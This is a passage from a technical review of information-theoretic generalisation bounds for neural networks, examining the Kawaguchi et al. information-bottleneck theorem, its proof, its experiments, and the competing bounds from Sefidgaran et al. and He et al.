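The counts of training examples in the cells follow a multinomial distribution, which extends repeated coin tosses to more than two outcomes. To control them, Kawaguchi and colleagues use a result from *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. For a pair with probability p, with probability at least 1 − δ,

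p − p̂ ≤ √( 2p ln(1/δ) / n )

This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality for rare pairs. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality allows a difference of 0.012 for any pair, while this bound allows 0.0024 for a pair with probability 0.01. The 2022 paper applied the bound to regions of the input space and needed an extra term because the loss could vary within a region. The loss for each label is constant within a cell of a layer, so the extra term isn't needed here.

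A layer may have a huge number of very rare values, so K has to exclude them. For each label y, the proof calls a value t typical if

−log₂ p(t|y) ≤ H(T_l|Y=y) + ε

Given the label, every typical value has a probability of at least 2^−(H(T_l|Y=y) + ε). Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 2^(H(T_l|Y=y) + ε) typical values. For a noiseless encoder, the average of H(T_l|Y=y) over the labels equals the superfluous information, I(X;T_l|Y). This count therefore brings the superfluous information into the bound and explains why the dependence is linear.

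The proof must also show that atypical values are rare. Tishby's argument relied on inputs with very many parts, and Hafez-Kolahi's proof used Markov's inequality, which put 1/ε in the exponent. Kawaguchi and colleagues instead describe each input as the product of its label and m nuisance variables, such as the lighting and the camera angle in a photograph. Let c be the most that changing one nuisance variable can change log₂ p(t|y). If the nuisance variables are independent, McDiarmid's inequality gives

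P(T_l is atypical | Y=y) ≤ e^(−2ε²/mc²)

They choose ε so that the right-hand side equals γ/√n, for any positive γ. With γ = 1, n = 10,000, m = 100 and c = 0.1 bits, ε is about 1.5 bits and at most 1 per cent of new examples are atypical. If c is 1 bit, ε rises to about 15 bits. The theorem therefore applies to inputs of any size, but a layer that is sensitive to nuisance variables has a larger G_2.

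Atypical new examples add at most γ/√n times the largest loss. Atypical training examples can add a further amount that shrinks like n^(−3/4), and this is zero if the network makes no training errors. Both amounts go into G_1/√n. The typical values add at most

Σ ℓ(t,y) √p(t,y) · √( 2 ln(2kK/δ) / n )

for k labels and at most K typical values per label. The sum at the front becomes G_3, and Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, question whether it stays small.

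### Counting the likely encoders

If training chooses the encoder after seeing S, the result for frequencies must hold for every encoder that training is likely to return. With M such encoders, the union bound adds ln M to the numerator. A network can compute enormously many encoders, but training returns most of them with very low probability.

The proof therefore uses the idea of typical values again, this time for encoders. S is random, so each encoder has some probability of being the one that training returns. The likely encoders are those with

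−log₂ P(φ_l) ≤ H(φ_l) + ε′

For a suitable ε′, training produces an encoder from a set of at most 2^(H(φ_l) + ε′) encoders with probability greater than 1 − δ. This set depends on the data distribution and the training method but not on the particular sample, so the union bound applies.

The entropy of the encoder has two parts:

H(φ_l) = I(φ_l;S) + H(φ_l|S)

If the random seed is fixed, the training set S determines the encoder, so H(φ_l|S) is zero. There are then about 2^I(φ_l;S) likely encoders, and a union bound over them adds I(φ_l;S) ln 2 to the numerator. For example, if a training method returns each of 1,024 encoders equally often, I(φ_l;S) is 10 bits, which adds about 6.9 to the numerator.

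If the seed is random instead, I(φ_l;S) may fall, because the encoder depends partly on the seed. But H(φ_l|S), which G_2 includes, rises. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that prevents anyone from lowering the bound just by describing the same training run differently.

The theorem combines two approaches that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had contrasted in 2019. It controls the layers up to T_l through model compression, which limits what the learned model stores about its training set. It controls the layers above T_l through input compression, which limits what a representation keeps about each input.

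A final union bound covers the choice of layer. For five layers, it adds only ln 5 (about 1.6) to the numerator. The inequality then holds for all five layers at once, so the smallest of the five right-hand sides is also a valid bound.

### One trained network and all possible training sets

The two information terms are averages over different things.

| Quantity | What it averages over | Does it depend on the sample drawn? |
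|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in the gap | New examples | Yes, through the trained network |
| Superfluous information | New examples, with the trained encoder held fixed | Yes, through the encoder |
| Encoder-data information | All training sets of size n | No |

Suppose that, in the eight-input example, training groups the inputs into halves for three-quarters of all training sets and into odd and even numbers for the rest. The encoder-data information is 0.81 bits, whichever grouping training returns. If it returns the halves, the superfluous information is zero and the sum is 0.81 bits. If it returns odd and even numbers, the superfluous information is 1 bit and the sum is 1.81 bits.

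A simpler proof would have used the most superfluous information that any encoder in a chosen class keeps. In this example that is 1 bit, even when training returns the halves. Kawaguchi and colleagues avoided this approach because enlarging the class could then make the bound worse even if the trained network stayed the same.

The mutual information between the encoder and its training data is harder to estimate, because a single trained network does not show how the encoder would have differed with other data. One can estimate it by retraining on many different training sets, or use an upper bound instead. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025), which builds on the 2023 theorem to derive a bound for language models, gives an upper bound on this information in terms of how far training moves the weights from their starting values.

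### From the input layer to the output

At the input layer, the encoder copies X regardless of the training set, so I(φ_l;S) is zero and the superfluous information is H(X|Y). The short form of the bound therefore has the same value for every network, including one that has memorised random labels. Only the constants can make the bound differ between networks at this layer.

At the output, the encoder is the whole network f. No layers remain above it that could overfit, and the superfluous information drops out:

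gap ≤ R √( (I(f;S) ln 2 + G_2) / 2n )

R is the largest loss. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that this recovers earlier bounds that depend only on the information a whole network shares with its training set.

Between these extremes, superfluous information falls or stays level with depth, while encoder-data information rises or stays level if it refers to the weights, because a deeper encoder includes all the weights of a shallower one. The theorem also holds with the weights up to layer l in place of φ_l. The minimum is at the layer where the sum of the terms, including the constants, is smallest.

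Transfer learning can lower both terms of the bound. I(φ_l;S) is zero for layers trained on other data and then frozen, so the bound can use the last frozen layer's low superfluous information while I(φ_l;S) stays at zero.

### What memorising adds to the bound

The memorising encoder outputs the label of each training input and 0 for everything else. It carries at most one bit about the input, but it reveals which inputs with label 1 were in the training set. Suppose that there are |X| equally likely inputs and that half of them have label 1. Each appears in the training set with probability q = 1 − e^(−n/|X|), so

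I(φ_l;S) ≈ (|X|/2) h(q)

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The classifier outputs T_l unchanged, so the encoder is the whole network and the output form of the bound applies, with R = 1 for the error rate. The table uses n = 50,000, as before, and leaves out G_2.

| Possible inputs | Superfluous information | Encoder-data information | √(I(φ_l;S) ln 2 / 2n) | Expected gap |
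|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 0.04 bits | 201,000 bits | 1.18 | 0.495 |
| 500,000 | 0.23 bits | 113,000 bits | 0.89 | 0.452 |
| 50,000 | 0.47 bits | 23,700 bits | 0.41 | 0.184 |
| 12,500 | 0.07 bits | 820 bits | 0.08 | 0.009 |

The exponential bound stays near 0.008 in all four cases. The new bound rises and falls with the gap and always exceeds it. With five million possible inputs, the new bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned almost nothing about new inputs.

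*Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (2024) uses a similar encoder to argue that any valid and general information-bottleneck bound must include both terms. This claim is too strong, because the example shows only that superfluous information is not enough by itself. Some other measure of how the encoder depends on the training set could also rule out memorisation.

### Continuous inputs and binning

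The theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs and encoders. With continuous inputs and an activation function such as tanh, I(X;T_l|Y) can be infinite. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that a ReLU network can avoid this for some continuous distributions. Suppose the inputs with one label form two clusters, and some weighted sum u is at least c in one cluster and at most −c in the other. Then ReLU(u + c) − ReLU(u − c) equals 2c throughout the first cluster and 0 throughout the second, so the layer carries at most one bit about the input, given that label. This shows that finite values are possible, but not that training produces them.

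For other networks, they apply the theorem to a binned version and add the same kind of rounding correction as before, twice the most that rounding can change the loss on any example. If the loss changes at most in proportion to the change in the activations, bins whose width is proportional to 1/√n make the correction shrink as fast as the rest of the bound. But quadrupling n then halves the width of every bin, which can increase the superfluous information by as much as one bit per neuron, or 128 bits in a layer of 128 neurons.

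A similar correction covers networks to which a researcher adds noise only for measurement. It grows in proportion to the noise.

### How the experiments estimated the two terms

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the sum I(X;T_l|Y) + I(φ_l;S) predicts the generalisation gap. They did not calculate the bound's constants or compare its full right-hand side with the gap.

They modelled the representation of each input as a Gaussian distribution and used two estimates of the information. One is the lower estimate that Galloway and colleagues also used, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size. Most of their main results use a larger estimate, which averages logarithms of probabilities instead:

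estimate = average over x and x′ of [ log p(t|x) − log p(t|x′) ]

Here t is a representation drawn for input x. For superfluous information, x and x′ have the same label.

This estimate can far exceed the true information. If every input has the same noise variance σ², as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the formula reduces to

estimate = (variance of the activations within a class, summed over neurons) / σ²

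in natural units. For one neuron whose activations follow a Gaussian distribution with 100 times the variance of the noise, the estimate is 100 natural units, or 144 bits. The true value is about 3.3 bits. In those experiments the estimate is really a measure of geometric compression, relative to a chosen amount of noise.

To estimate the encoder-data information, they trained on several datasets and used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights a network passes through during training. They then applied the same formula, with weights in place of representations and training sets in place of inputs. The estimate is large when different training sets lead to very different weights.

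### Small networks with the layer's information held fixed

The first experiment used 216 small networks that sorted points on a plane into five classes. Each had 50 training points and 250 test points. Training held one estimate of I(X;T_l) for the last hidden layer near 1.5, about half its value without the constraint. Kawaguchi and colleagues then discarded 36 networks with training accuracy below 85 per cent, leaving 180.

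They also trained 144 networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST without the constraint. The table gives Pearson correlations with the gap in loss. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

| Predictor | Small networks | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;T_l) | 0.371 | 0.547 | 0.515 |
| Superfluous information | 0.384 | 0.535 | 0.512 |
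| Encoder-data information | 0.021 | 0.704 | 0.319 |
| Superfluous plus encoder-data | 0.021 | 0.733 | 0.322 |
| Superfluous plus rescaled encoder-data | 0.413 | 0.624 | 0.644 |

I(X;T_l) could still vary among the small networks because the constraint applied to the lower estimate on the training points, while the correlation uses the higher estimate on 500 newly generated points.

The combined figure of 0.413 depends on rescaling. The raw estimates of encoder-data information were so large that adding the superfluous information made no difference. Because the two terms came from different estimation methods, Kawaguchi and colleagues multiplied the encoder-data estimates by a factor that gave both terms similar averages. The theorem has no such factor, since both of its terms are measured in bits. Rescaling also doubled the correlation on FashionMNIST but lowered it on MNIST, where the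 encoder-data information alone correlated more strongly than the rescaled sum.

With 180 networks, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.06, so a rise from 0.371 or 0.384 to 0.413 could be due to chance. The MNIST and FashionMNIST results are better evidence that the encoder term raises the correlation, since on each dataset some version of the sum had a clearly higher one than superfluous information alone.

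Another experiment on the small task used noiseless networks and ten bins per neuron. The binned I(X;T_l) had a correlation of 0.303 with the gap, and no combined measure exceeded 0.242. When training included an information-bottleneck penalty, the correlation for I(X;T_l) fell to −0.044, and the best combined measure reached 0.082. Kawaguchi and colleagues count the difference between −0.044 and 0.082 as an improvement from adding the encoder term, but with roughly a hundred networks in each group, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

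### Minimum or average over layers

The largest experiment used 540 residual networks, a standard type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The networks varied in depth, strength of regularisation and batch size, with three settings of each, and were trained on five training sets of 15,000 images with four random seeds. Kawaguchi and colleagues measured five layers, from the input to the last hidden layer, and compared several ways of summarising them. Spearman's correlation compares only how the networks rank, so it does not require a straight-line relationship.

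| Predictor of the gap in loss | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Superfluous information, average over layers | 0.848 | 0.214 |
| Superfluous information, minimum | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Encoder-data information of the whole network | 0.537 | 0.292 |
| Combined, average over layers | 0.443 | 0.278 |
| Combined, maximum | 0.571 | 0.299 |
| Combined, minimum | 0.863 | 0.851 |

The minimum over layers is clearly the best summary of the combined quantity. A sum over the five layers would have the same low correlation as the average, because the average is the sum divided by five. The estimates for the network with the lowest test loss help explain this.

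| Layer | Superfluous information | Encoder-data information | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 57,800 | 0 | 57,800 |
| After the first convolution | 17,800 | 3,700 | 21,500 |
| After the first residual block | 15,400 | 949,000 | 964,000 |
| After the second residual block | 7,700 | 2,125,000 | 2,132,000 |
| After the third residual block | 5,300 | 5,824,000 | 5,830,000 |

The average of the sums is 1.8 million, nearly all of it from the encoder-data information of the last three layers, so it behaves much like encoder-data information alone, which is a weaker predictor. The minimum falls at the second layer, where superfluous information makes up 83 per cent of the sum. The minimum may therefore do well largely because it excludes the layers with huge encoder estimates. Testing the second layer's superfluous information alone would check this directly, but the paper reports such single-layer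 results only for the first and last layers.

The average of superfluous information alone has a rank correlation of 0.848 with the gap, almost as high as the combined minimum's 0.863. Its Pearson correlation is low, so it puts the networks in roughly the right order but is not proportional to the gap. In the network above, the input layer accounts for more than half of this average.

The information at the input layer cannot depend on the network, since two networks trained on the same images have the same H(X|Y). Yet the estimate at the input had a Spearman correlation of 0.648 with the gap, which is suspicious. The likely cause is the choice of noise. The method selected σ for each layer by how well it fitted the activations, but also required the estimated information to fall with depth. It worked backwards from the last layer, so the noise at the input depended on the layers above. A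 second method, which set the noise at each layer from its largest activation, gave a correlation of 0.0005 at the input. Part of the average's success therefore seems to come from the estimation method.

The second method also changed the ranking of the predictors. Under this method, the minimum of I(X;T_l) alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.852 with the gap in loss, while no combined measure exceeded 0.844. This contradicts the claim by Kawaguchi and colleagues that the best combined measure beat the best single one under both methods, although the best combined measure did have a higher rank correlation, at 0.821 against 0.798.

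Training error, a much simpler predictor, had a rank correlation of −0.811 and a Pearson correlation of −0.849 with the gap in loss, so networks with lower training error tended to have larger gaps. In absolute value, these correlations nearly match those of the combined minimum. For the gap in error rate, the Pearson correlation was −0.883 for training error and 0.756 for the combined minimum.

The 540 networks also cover only 27 combinations of depth, regularisation and batch size. The best-performing version of the encoder estimate averages over training sets and seeds, so it has just one value per layer for each combination. The paper notes that the results clustered mainly by batch size and regularisation. The correlations therefore partly reflect that some training settings lead to larger gaps, and they provide less evidence about networks trained with the same settings.

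### Why correlation does not test the size of the bound

Multiplying a predictor by a thousand leaves both correlations unchanged, but it makes the bound about 32 times larger. The experiments can therefore show that the two information terms are related to the gap, but not that the bound is small enough to be useful.

Some of the CIFAR-10 estimates are certainly too large. An image in this dataset has 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each, so its entropy cannot exceed 24,576 bits. The estimate at the input layer is 57,800, more than twice that maximum.

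Taken at face value, the smallest sum in the table, 21,500, gives a value between 1.0 and 1.2 for the square root in the bound, depending on whether the estimates are in bits or natural units. This is before multiplying by G_3 or adding the other constants. The average gap in error rate across the 540 networks was 0.124. The true information, and therefore the bound, may be much lower than these estimates suggest, but a correlation cannot show by how much. Testing the bound's size would require its constants and more accurate estimates of both terms, to compare the full right-hand side with the measured gap, as Galloway and colleagues did for the exponential bound.

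## Objections to the 2023 theorem and bounds in other quantities

The short form of the 2023 theorem leaves out G_1, G_2 and G_3 because Kawaguchi and colleagues treat them as constants. But a constant can be very large at any practical sample size, and G_3 can bring back the exponential dependence on information that the theorem was meant to remove.

### The factor in front of the square root

G_3 multiplies the square root in the bound. Its definition, for k labels, is

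G_3 = max over y of Σ_t ℓ(t,y) √( 2k · p(t|y) )

The sum runs over the typical values t of the layer for label y, and ℓ(t,y) is the trained network's loss when the layer takes the value t. Suppose that there are K typical values, all equally likely, and that the loss is 1 for each. Every term is then √(2k/K), and the K terms add up to √(2kK). Kawaguchi and colleagues do not work through this case, but it follows directly from their definition. For a noiseless layer K equals 2^I(X;T_l|Y), so the leading term of the bound for a fixed encoder becomes

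√( 2k · 2^I(X;T_l|Y) · (I(X;T_l|Y) ln 2 + G_2) / n )

This bound is exponential too. If the layer also determines the label in a balanced task, the bound's leading term is larger than that of the exponential compression bound by a factor of 2√(I(X;T_l|Y) ln 2 + G_2).

A loss of 1 everywhere is the worst case, a classifier that is always wrong. G_3 uses the trained network's own losses, so values that the network classifies correctly add nothing. If a noiseless network makes no training errors, only pairs of value and label that are missing from the training set can contribute to G_3. The table shows both cases for ten balanced labels and n = 50,000, leaving out G_1 and G_2.

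| Superfluous information | Values per label | Square root alone | With G_3, all values wrong | With G_3, all unseen values wrong | Gap if all unseen values are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.012 | 1.7 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 0.014 | 12 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 0.017 | 76 | 76 | 1.00 |

A layer with 15 bits has about 330,000 pairs of value and label, far more than the number of training examples, so the upper layers could be wrong on most new inputs. The full bound accounts for this, but the short form, which keeps only the square root, makes even 20 bits of superfluous information look almost harmless.

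G_3 also explains the heavy-tailed example, in which 2^92 rare inputs shared a label and the short form gave 0.00004 when the true gap was 0.01. In that example, G_3 is about 2^47, or 10^14.

Small losses can limit G_3. Kawaguchi and colleagues rank the values for each label by ℓ(t,y)² p(t|y) and prove that if this quantity falls at least exponentially down the ranking, G_3 has an upper bound that does not depend on K. For example, suppose there are ten labels and, within each class, the j-th most common misclassified value has probability at most 0.01e^(−j/10). The error rate is then at most 9.5 per cent and G_3 at most 8.7, however many other values the layer takes. Errors spread evenly over a huge number of rare values break the condition. Nobody can check the condition from the training set alone, because it concerns losses on values that the training set may not contain.

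G_2 is less of a problem. It depends mainly on how sensitive the layer is to nuisance variables. For a layer that copies 784 independent pixels, each black with probability 0.1, the superfluous information is 368 bits, and G_2 adds the equivalent of about 146 more bits at n = 50,000.

### How much a learned encoder can reveal

With a fixed random seed, H(φ_l|S) is zero, so the encoder-data information is the entropy of the learned encoder, H(φ_l). The theorem divides this entropy by n, so the bound's usefulness depends on the number of bits per training example. Even if every other term were zero and G_3 were 1, the bound would be below 0.5 only if the entropy were less than 0.36 bits per example, or about 18,000 bits for 50,000 examples. The table compares this limit with some possible sizes.

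| What training returns | I(φ_l;S) | Bits per example | Square root at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 encoders, equally often | 10 bits | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Any setting of 432 32-bit weights, equally often | 13,824 bits | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Any setting of a million 32-bit weights, equally often | 32 million bits | 640 | 21 |
| A different encoder for every training set, with 1,000 bits of entropy per example | 50 million bits | 1,000 | 26 |

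A convolutional layer with 16 filters that cover 3 × 3 patches of a colour image has 432 weights, so the second row gives an upper limit for a small first layer. The bound in the last row does not improve with more data, because the entropy of the training set grows in proportion to n. Ordinary training of a large network is probably closer to the last two rows than to the first, since changing one training image usually changes the final weights at least slightly. Rounding the weights could greatly lower the entropy, but the bound would then need a correction for the effect of rounding on the loss.

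Kawaguchi and colleagues analyse two possible distributions of probability over the encoders. If the i-th most likely encoder has probability at most C/i^α with α above 1, the encoder's entropy stays bounded however many encoders the network could compute. If the probabilities fall more slowly than 1/i, the remaining constant is still bounded, but the entropy grows like the logarithm of the number of encoders, which is the penalty in the finite-class bound. The theorem therefore improves on counting encoders only if training strongly favours a small share of them.

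Their CIFAR-10 estimates cannot show which case applies. For their best network, the estimated information between the encoder and the training data, divided by the 15,000 training images, is 0.25 per image after the first convolution, then 63, 142 and 388 after the three residual blocks. However, these estimates compare only five training sets, and knowing which of the five produced a network gives at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The estimates therefore measure how far apart the five sets of weights are, not how many bits the weights contain about a fresh training set.

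### The criticisms from 2023

Sefidgaran and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that I(X;T_l) measures generalisation. First, the existing bounds that use it are too large or otherwise unconvincing. Second, experiments link generalisation to geometric compression instead. Third, reversible relabelling does not change mutual information, so mutual information does not favour simple encoders or simple decision boundaries. Fourth, it can be infinite when a noiseless network has continuous inputs.

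The evidence for the second reason is mixed. Adilova and colleagues later found only weak correlations between information and the generalisation gap, but the correlations were strong in the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, partly because of how the researchers had chosen the noise. The third and fourth reasons are mathematical facts, though the third does not invalidate a bound.

They also make three specific criticisms of the 2023 theorem. One is that I(φ_l;S) need not stay constant as n grows, since both the training set and the result of training change with n. Kawaguchi and colleagues could answer that they never assume it is constant, since their main theorem keeps it as a separate term. The practical concern remains, because the bound never shrinks if this term grows in proportion to n.

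Another criticism is that the theorem really depends on entropies. G_2 contains H(T_l|X,Y) and H(φ_l|S), and adding these to the two information terms gives

I(X;T_l|Y) + H(T_l|X,Y) = H(T_l|Y)

I(φ_l;S) + H(φ_l|S) = H(φ_l)

This is correct. It makes no difference to a noiseless network trained with a fixed seed, because both extra terms are then zero. But it means that noise helps less than the information terms suggest, because noise in a layer can lower I(X;T_l|Y) while raising H(T_l|Y), which makes the bound worse.

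The last criticism, from Sefidgaran and colleagues, is that G_3 may grow like 2^H(T_l|Y) unless the losses meet the condition on how fast they fall. The calculation above shows that for equally likely values G_3 grows like the square root of that, which is still exponential in H(T_l|Y). In the theorem's defence, G_3 is constant in n for a fixed distribution, and the 2023 paper states the condition openly. Neither point shows that G_3 is small for a trained network, so this is the most serious of the three criticisms.

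### Information held by the whole model

An older family of bounds has no term for any layer. Russo and Zou (2016) and Xu and Raginsky (2017) limited the average gap by the information that the whole trained network f contains about its training set. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

E[gap] ≤ √( I(f;S) ln 2 / 2n )

The proof compares the real situation, P, with an imaginary one, Q, in which f comes from a separate training set. Under Q the average gap on S is zero. For any function g, a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan gives

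E_P[g] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^g]

where D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here equal to I(f;S) ln 2. Taking g to be λ times the gap makes the last term at most λ²/8n. Dividing by λ gives E[gap] ≤ I(f;S) ln 2/λ + λ/8n, and the best choice of λ gives the bound.

The output-layer form of the 2023 theorem contains the same information term as the older bound. The theorem holds with high probability for individual training runs, while the older bound holds only for the average over runs. However, the older bound does not include H(φ_l|S), so randomness in training can lower the bound without a penalty. It still becomes infinite if training is deterministic and the weights record continuous data exactly.

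Conditional mutual information avoids the infinity. In a scheme that Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed in 2020, someone draws n pairs of examples and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The bound uses how much the trained model reveals about the tosses once all 2n examples are known. There are only n tosses, so the answer is at most n bits. Later versions measure what the model's predictions reveal, which can be much less than what its weights reveal. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version for predictions, in which only the labels of the 2n examples are known:

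E[gap] ≤ √( 2R / n )

Here R is the information, in nats, that the 2n predictions give about the tosses. If the predictions reveal every toss, the right-hand side is 1.18, which is vacuous but finite.

R can be small when the classifier is simple. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the classifier outputs 1 above a learned threshold. A threshold can label 2n different numbers in only 2n + 1 ways, so R is at most ln(2n + 1). With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.045. If the labels are balanced, describing the predictions one at a time takes about one bit each, and the same formula then gives 1.67 for every n. Sefidgaran and colleagues use this example to show why a penalty on mutual information can fail to reflect a classifier's simplicity. The example does not weaken the 2023 theorem, because a 32-bit threshold has at most 32 bits of encoder-data information, so the output-layer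 form gives about 0.033 before including its other constants.

### Describing training and test representations together

Predictions make a poor target for a penalty during training, since the easiest way to simplify them is to predict badly. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore extended the method to the representation T_l. Their bound uses a description length, MDL, which measures how hard it is to describe the representations of n training inputs and n test inputs together:

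E[gap] ≤ 2 √( (2·MDL + k + 2) / n ) + ε

MDL is the average divergence between the encoder's distribution over the 2n representations and a reference distribution called the prior. The prior may depend on the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but it must be symmetric, meaning that the probability stays the same if two inputs with the same label swap representations. Under such a prior, training and test representations with the same label are interchangeable, so no classifier built on them can do systematically better on the training set than on the test set. The divergence measures how far the encoder departs from this prior. The k + 2 allows for the two sets containing different numbers of each label.

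The bound holds for any upper layers, including ones trained on S, and has no separate term for I(φ_l;S). The memorising encoder shows why it doesn't need one. Among the roughly n inputs with label 1, half are training inputs with the value 1 and half are test inputs with the value 0. A symmetric prior must give every arrangement of these values equal probability. There are about 2^n arrangements, so the description length is about n bits and the bound is 2.35, which is vacuous, as it should be for an encoder that memorises its training set.

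The symmetry also has a drawback, which follows from the definition of the prior. In the example with eight inputs, layer 2 takes two equally likely values within each class. Even if this layer was not trained on S, a symmetric prior must spread its probability over about 2^(2n) arrangements, so the description length is about 2n bits. The bound is then 3.3 at every sample size, compared with 0.17 for the finite-class bound at n = 100. For any noiseless layer with far fewer values than there are examples, the description length is about 2n times the superfluous information estimated from the training and test inputs together. The bound is below 1 only if the layer has less than about 0.09 bits of superfluous information. This bound avoids G_3 and the encoder term, but it does not divide the superfluous information by n.

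The term ε can avoid this problem because it lets the proof replace the encoder with a rounded or noisy version, used only to calculate the description length, as long as the replacement changes the average gap by at most ε. If the upper layers give both of layer 2's values in a class the same label, merging the values doesn't change the gap. The description length is then zero, and the bound is 0.04 at n = 10,000.

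Rounding also allows the bound to be finite for noiseless encoders with continuous inputs, whose exact description length would be infinite. Sefidgaran and colleagues give the example of a layer that maps a number x between 0 and 1 to −1 + x/5 if x is below 0.5 and to 1 + x/5 if it is above. The layer's mutual information with its input is infinite, but replacing each value with the centre of its cluster moves it by at most 0.05 and leaves one bit. The bound therefore reflects geometric compression. They acknowledge in a footnote that this technique also works for earlier information bounds, and Kawaguchi and colleagues use a version of it for binning. Being finite is therefore not an advantage over the 2023 theorem. However, the ε term needs only a small average change, while the binning correction uses the largest change on any example.

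### A faster rate and mixture priors

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, removed the square root for networks that make no training errors. With the description length in bits, their bound is roughly

E[gap] ≲ MDL / n + a correction for unequal label counts

At 0.1 bits per training example, the 2023 formula gives 0.74 and the leading term here gives 0.10. (The 2025 paper quotes the older bound without its leading factor of 2, which would make it 0.37.)

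The correction is sometimes large enough to matter. Sefidgaran and colleagues calculated that it was about ten times smaller than the gap for CIFAR-10 with a training error of 5 per cent. But with no training errors, ten balanced labels, 50,000 examples and a test error of 10 per cent, their formula gives about 0.04. The correction also shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n, so it dominates for large n if the description length stays fixed.

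Both papers use the description length as a training penalty. The standard method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), makes the encoder output a Gaussian distribution for each input and penalises its divergence from one fixed Gaussian. The 2023 paper instead gives each label its own five Gaussians, which move during training to follow the representations. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder and a single linear layer on top, the best five-run average test accuracy was 62.5 per cent for VIB, 64 per cent for the new penalty and 65 per cent for a version that rounds the representations by adding noise.

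The 2025 paper combines the Gaussians for each label into a weighted mixture. At each training step, the method computes how well each Gaussian fits each representation, then moves the Gaussians towards the representations they fit best. The table gives the best average test accuracy over five runs.

| Encoder and dataset | No penalty | VIB | Separate Gaussians per label | Gaussian mixture per label |
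|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Small network, USPS (digits) | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Small network, INTEL (images) | 75.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The mixture did best in all five cases, beating the separate Gaussians by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Choosing the strength of each penalty by test accuracy gives the penalised networks a slight advantage over the unpenalised ones, but the order of the three penalties is consistent.

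These results support the penalty more than the bound. Test inputs are unavailable during training, so the penalty covers only the training half of the description length, and a memorising encoder makes that half short.

The penalty is also closer to mutual information than the criticisms of 2023 suggest. Sefidgaran and colleagues note that the prior with the smallest total divergence from a set of distributions is their average. If the set contains the representations of all training inputs with one label, the mean divergence from that average estimates the superfluous information for that label. With a prior fitted to each label, the penalty is therefore an upper estimate of I(X;T_l|Y), while with VIB's single prior it is an upper estimate of I(X;T_l). This difference may explain part of the gains over VIB, which would support using superfluous information, as the 2023 theorem does, rather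 than I(X;T_l).

### Divergences between training and new inputs

He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the older approach based on the whole model but split it at a layer. For the error rate, their bound is

|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √( (A_l + D_l) / 2 )

A_l is the information that the weights above layer l give about the label and representation of training example i, once the weights up to that layer are known. D_l is the divergence between two joint distributions of representation and label, the first for that training example and the second for a new example. Both quantities are in nats. At the input, D_l is zero and the formula becomes a whole-model bound that treats the training examples one at a time. At the output, A_l is zero because no weights lie above that layer.

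Processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them, so the bound falls or stays level from each layer to the next. This holds within one network and does not show that a deeper network has a smaller generalisation gap. If every layer is one-to-one, the bound is the same at each layer.

The memorising encoder is a test case for the output-layer version. With five million possible inputs and 50,000 examples, a training input with label 1 always gets the value 1, while a new input with that label gets it with probability about 0.01. The divergence is about 2.3, and the bound is 1.07 for a true gap of 0.495. The bound reflects the memorisation, but it would be infinite with infinitely many possible inputs, since a new input would never get the value 1.

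For layers with finitely many values, He and colleagues also derive a simpler bound that depends on the probability of the rarest pair of value and label. It is of no use for error rates, which cannot exceed 1. With two labels and two values the bound is at least 1.18, and it does not shrink as n grows.

Their other bound replaces the divergence with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. For each layer, the bound multiplies this distance by the largest factor by which the later layers could stretch it, or by 1 if that factor is below 1. It then takes the smallest result, and He and colleagues call the layer that gives it the generalisation funnel. For the memorising encoder, the value at the output is 0.495, which is exactly the gap. Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the activations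 and can rise or fall with depth, so the smallest value need not be at the output.

### The cases worked out in 2024

He and colleagues calculated both bounds for points drawn from two Gaussian clouds, one per label, and a linear network with a tanh output. For d-dimensional inputs the divergence bound is

2 √( r_l (ln(n/(n−1)) − 1/n) + d/n )

where r_l is the average rank of the product of the weight matrices up to layer l, that is, the number of independent directions that survive. The rank falls with depth, so the bound does too, but by very little. With two-dimensional inputs and 100 examples, it falls from 0.2836 at the input to 0.2832 at the output. The term with r_l shrinks like 1/n² and the other like 1/n, so the benefit becomes even smaller with more data. Adding layers doesn't change the output value at all, because the final rank is always one.

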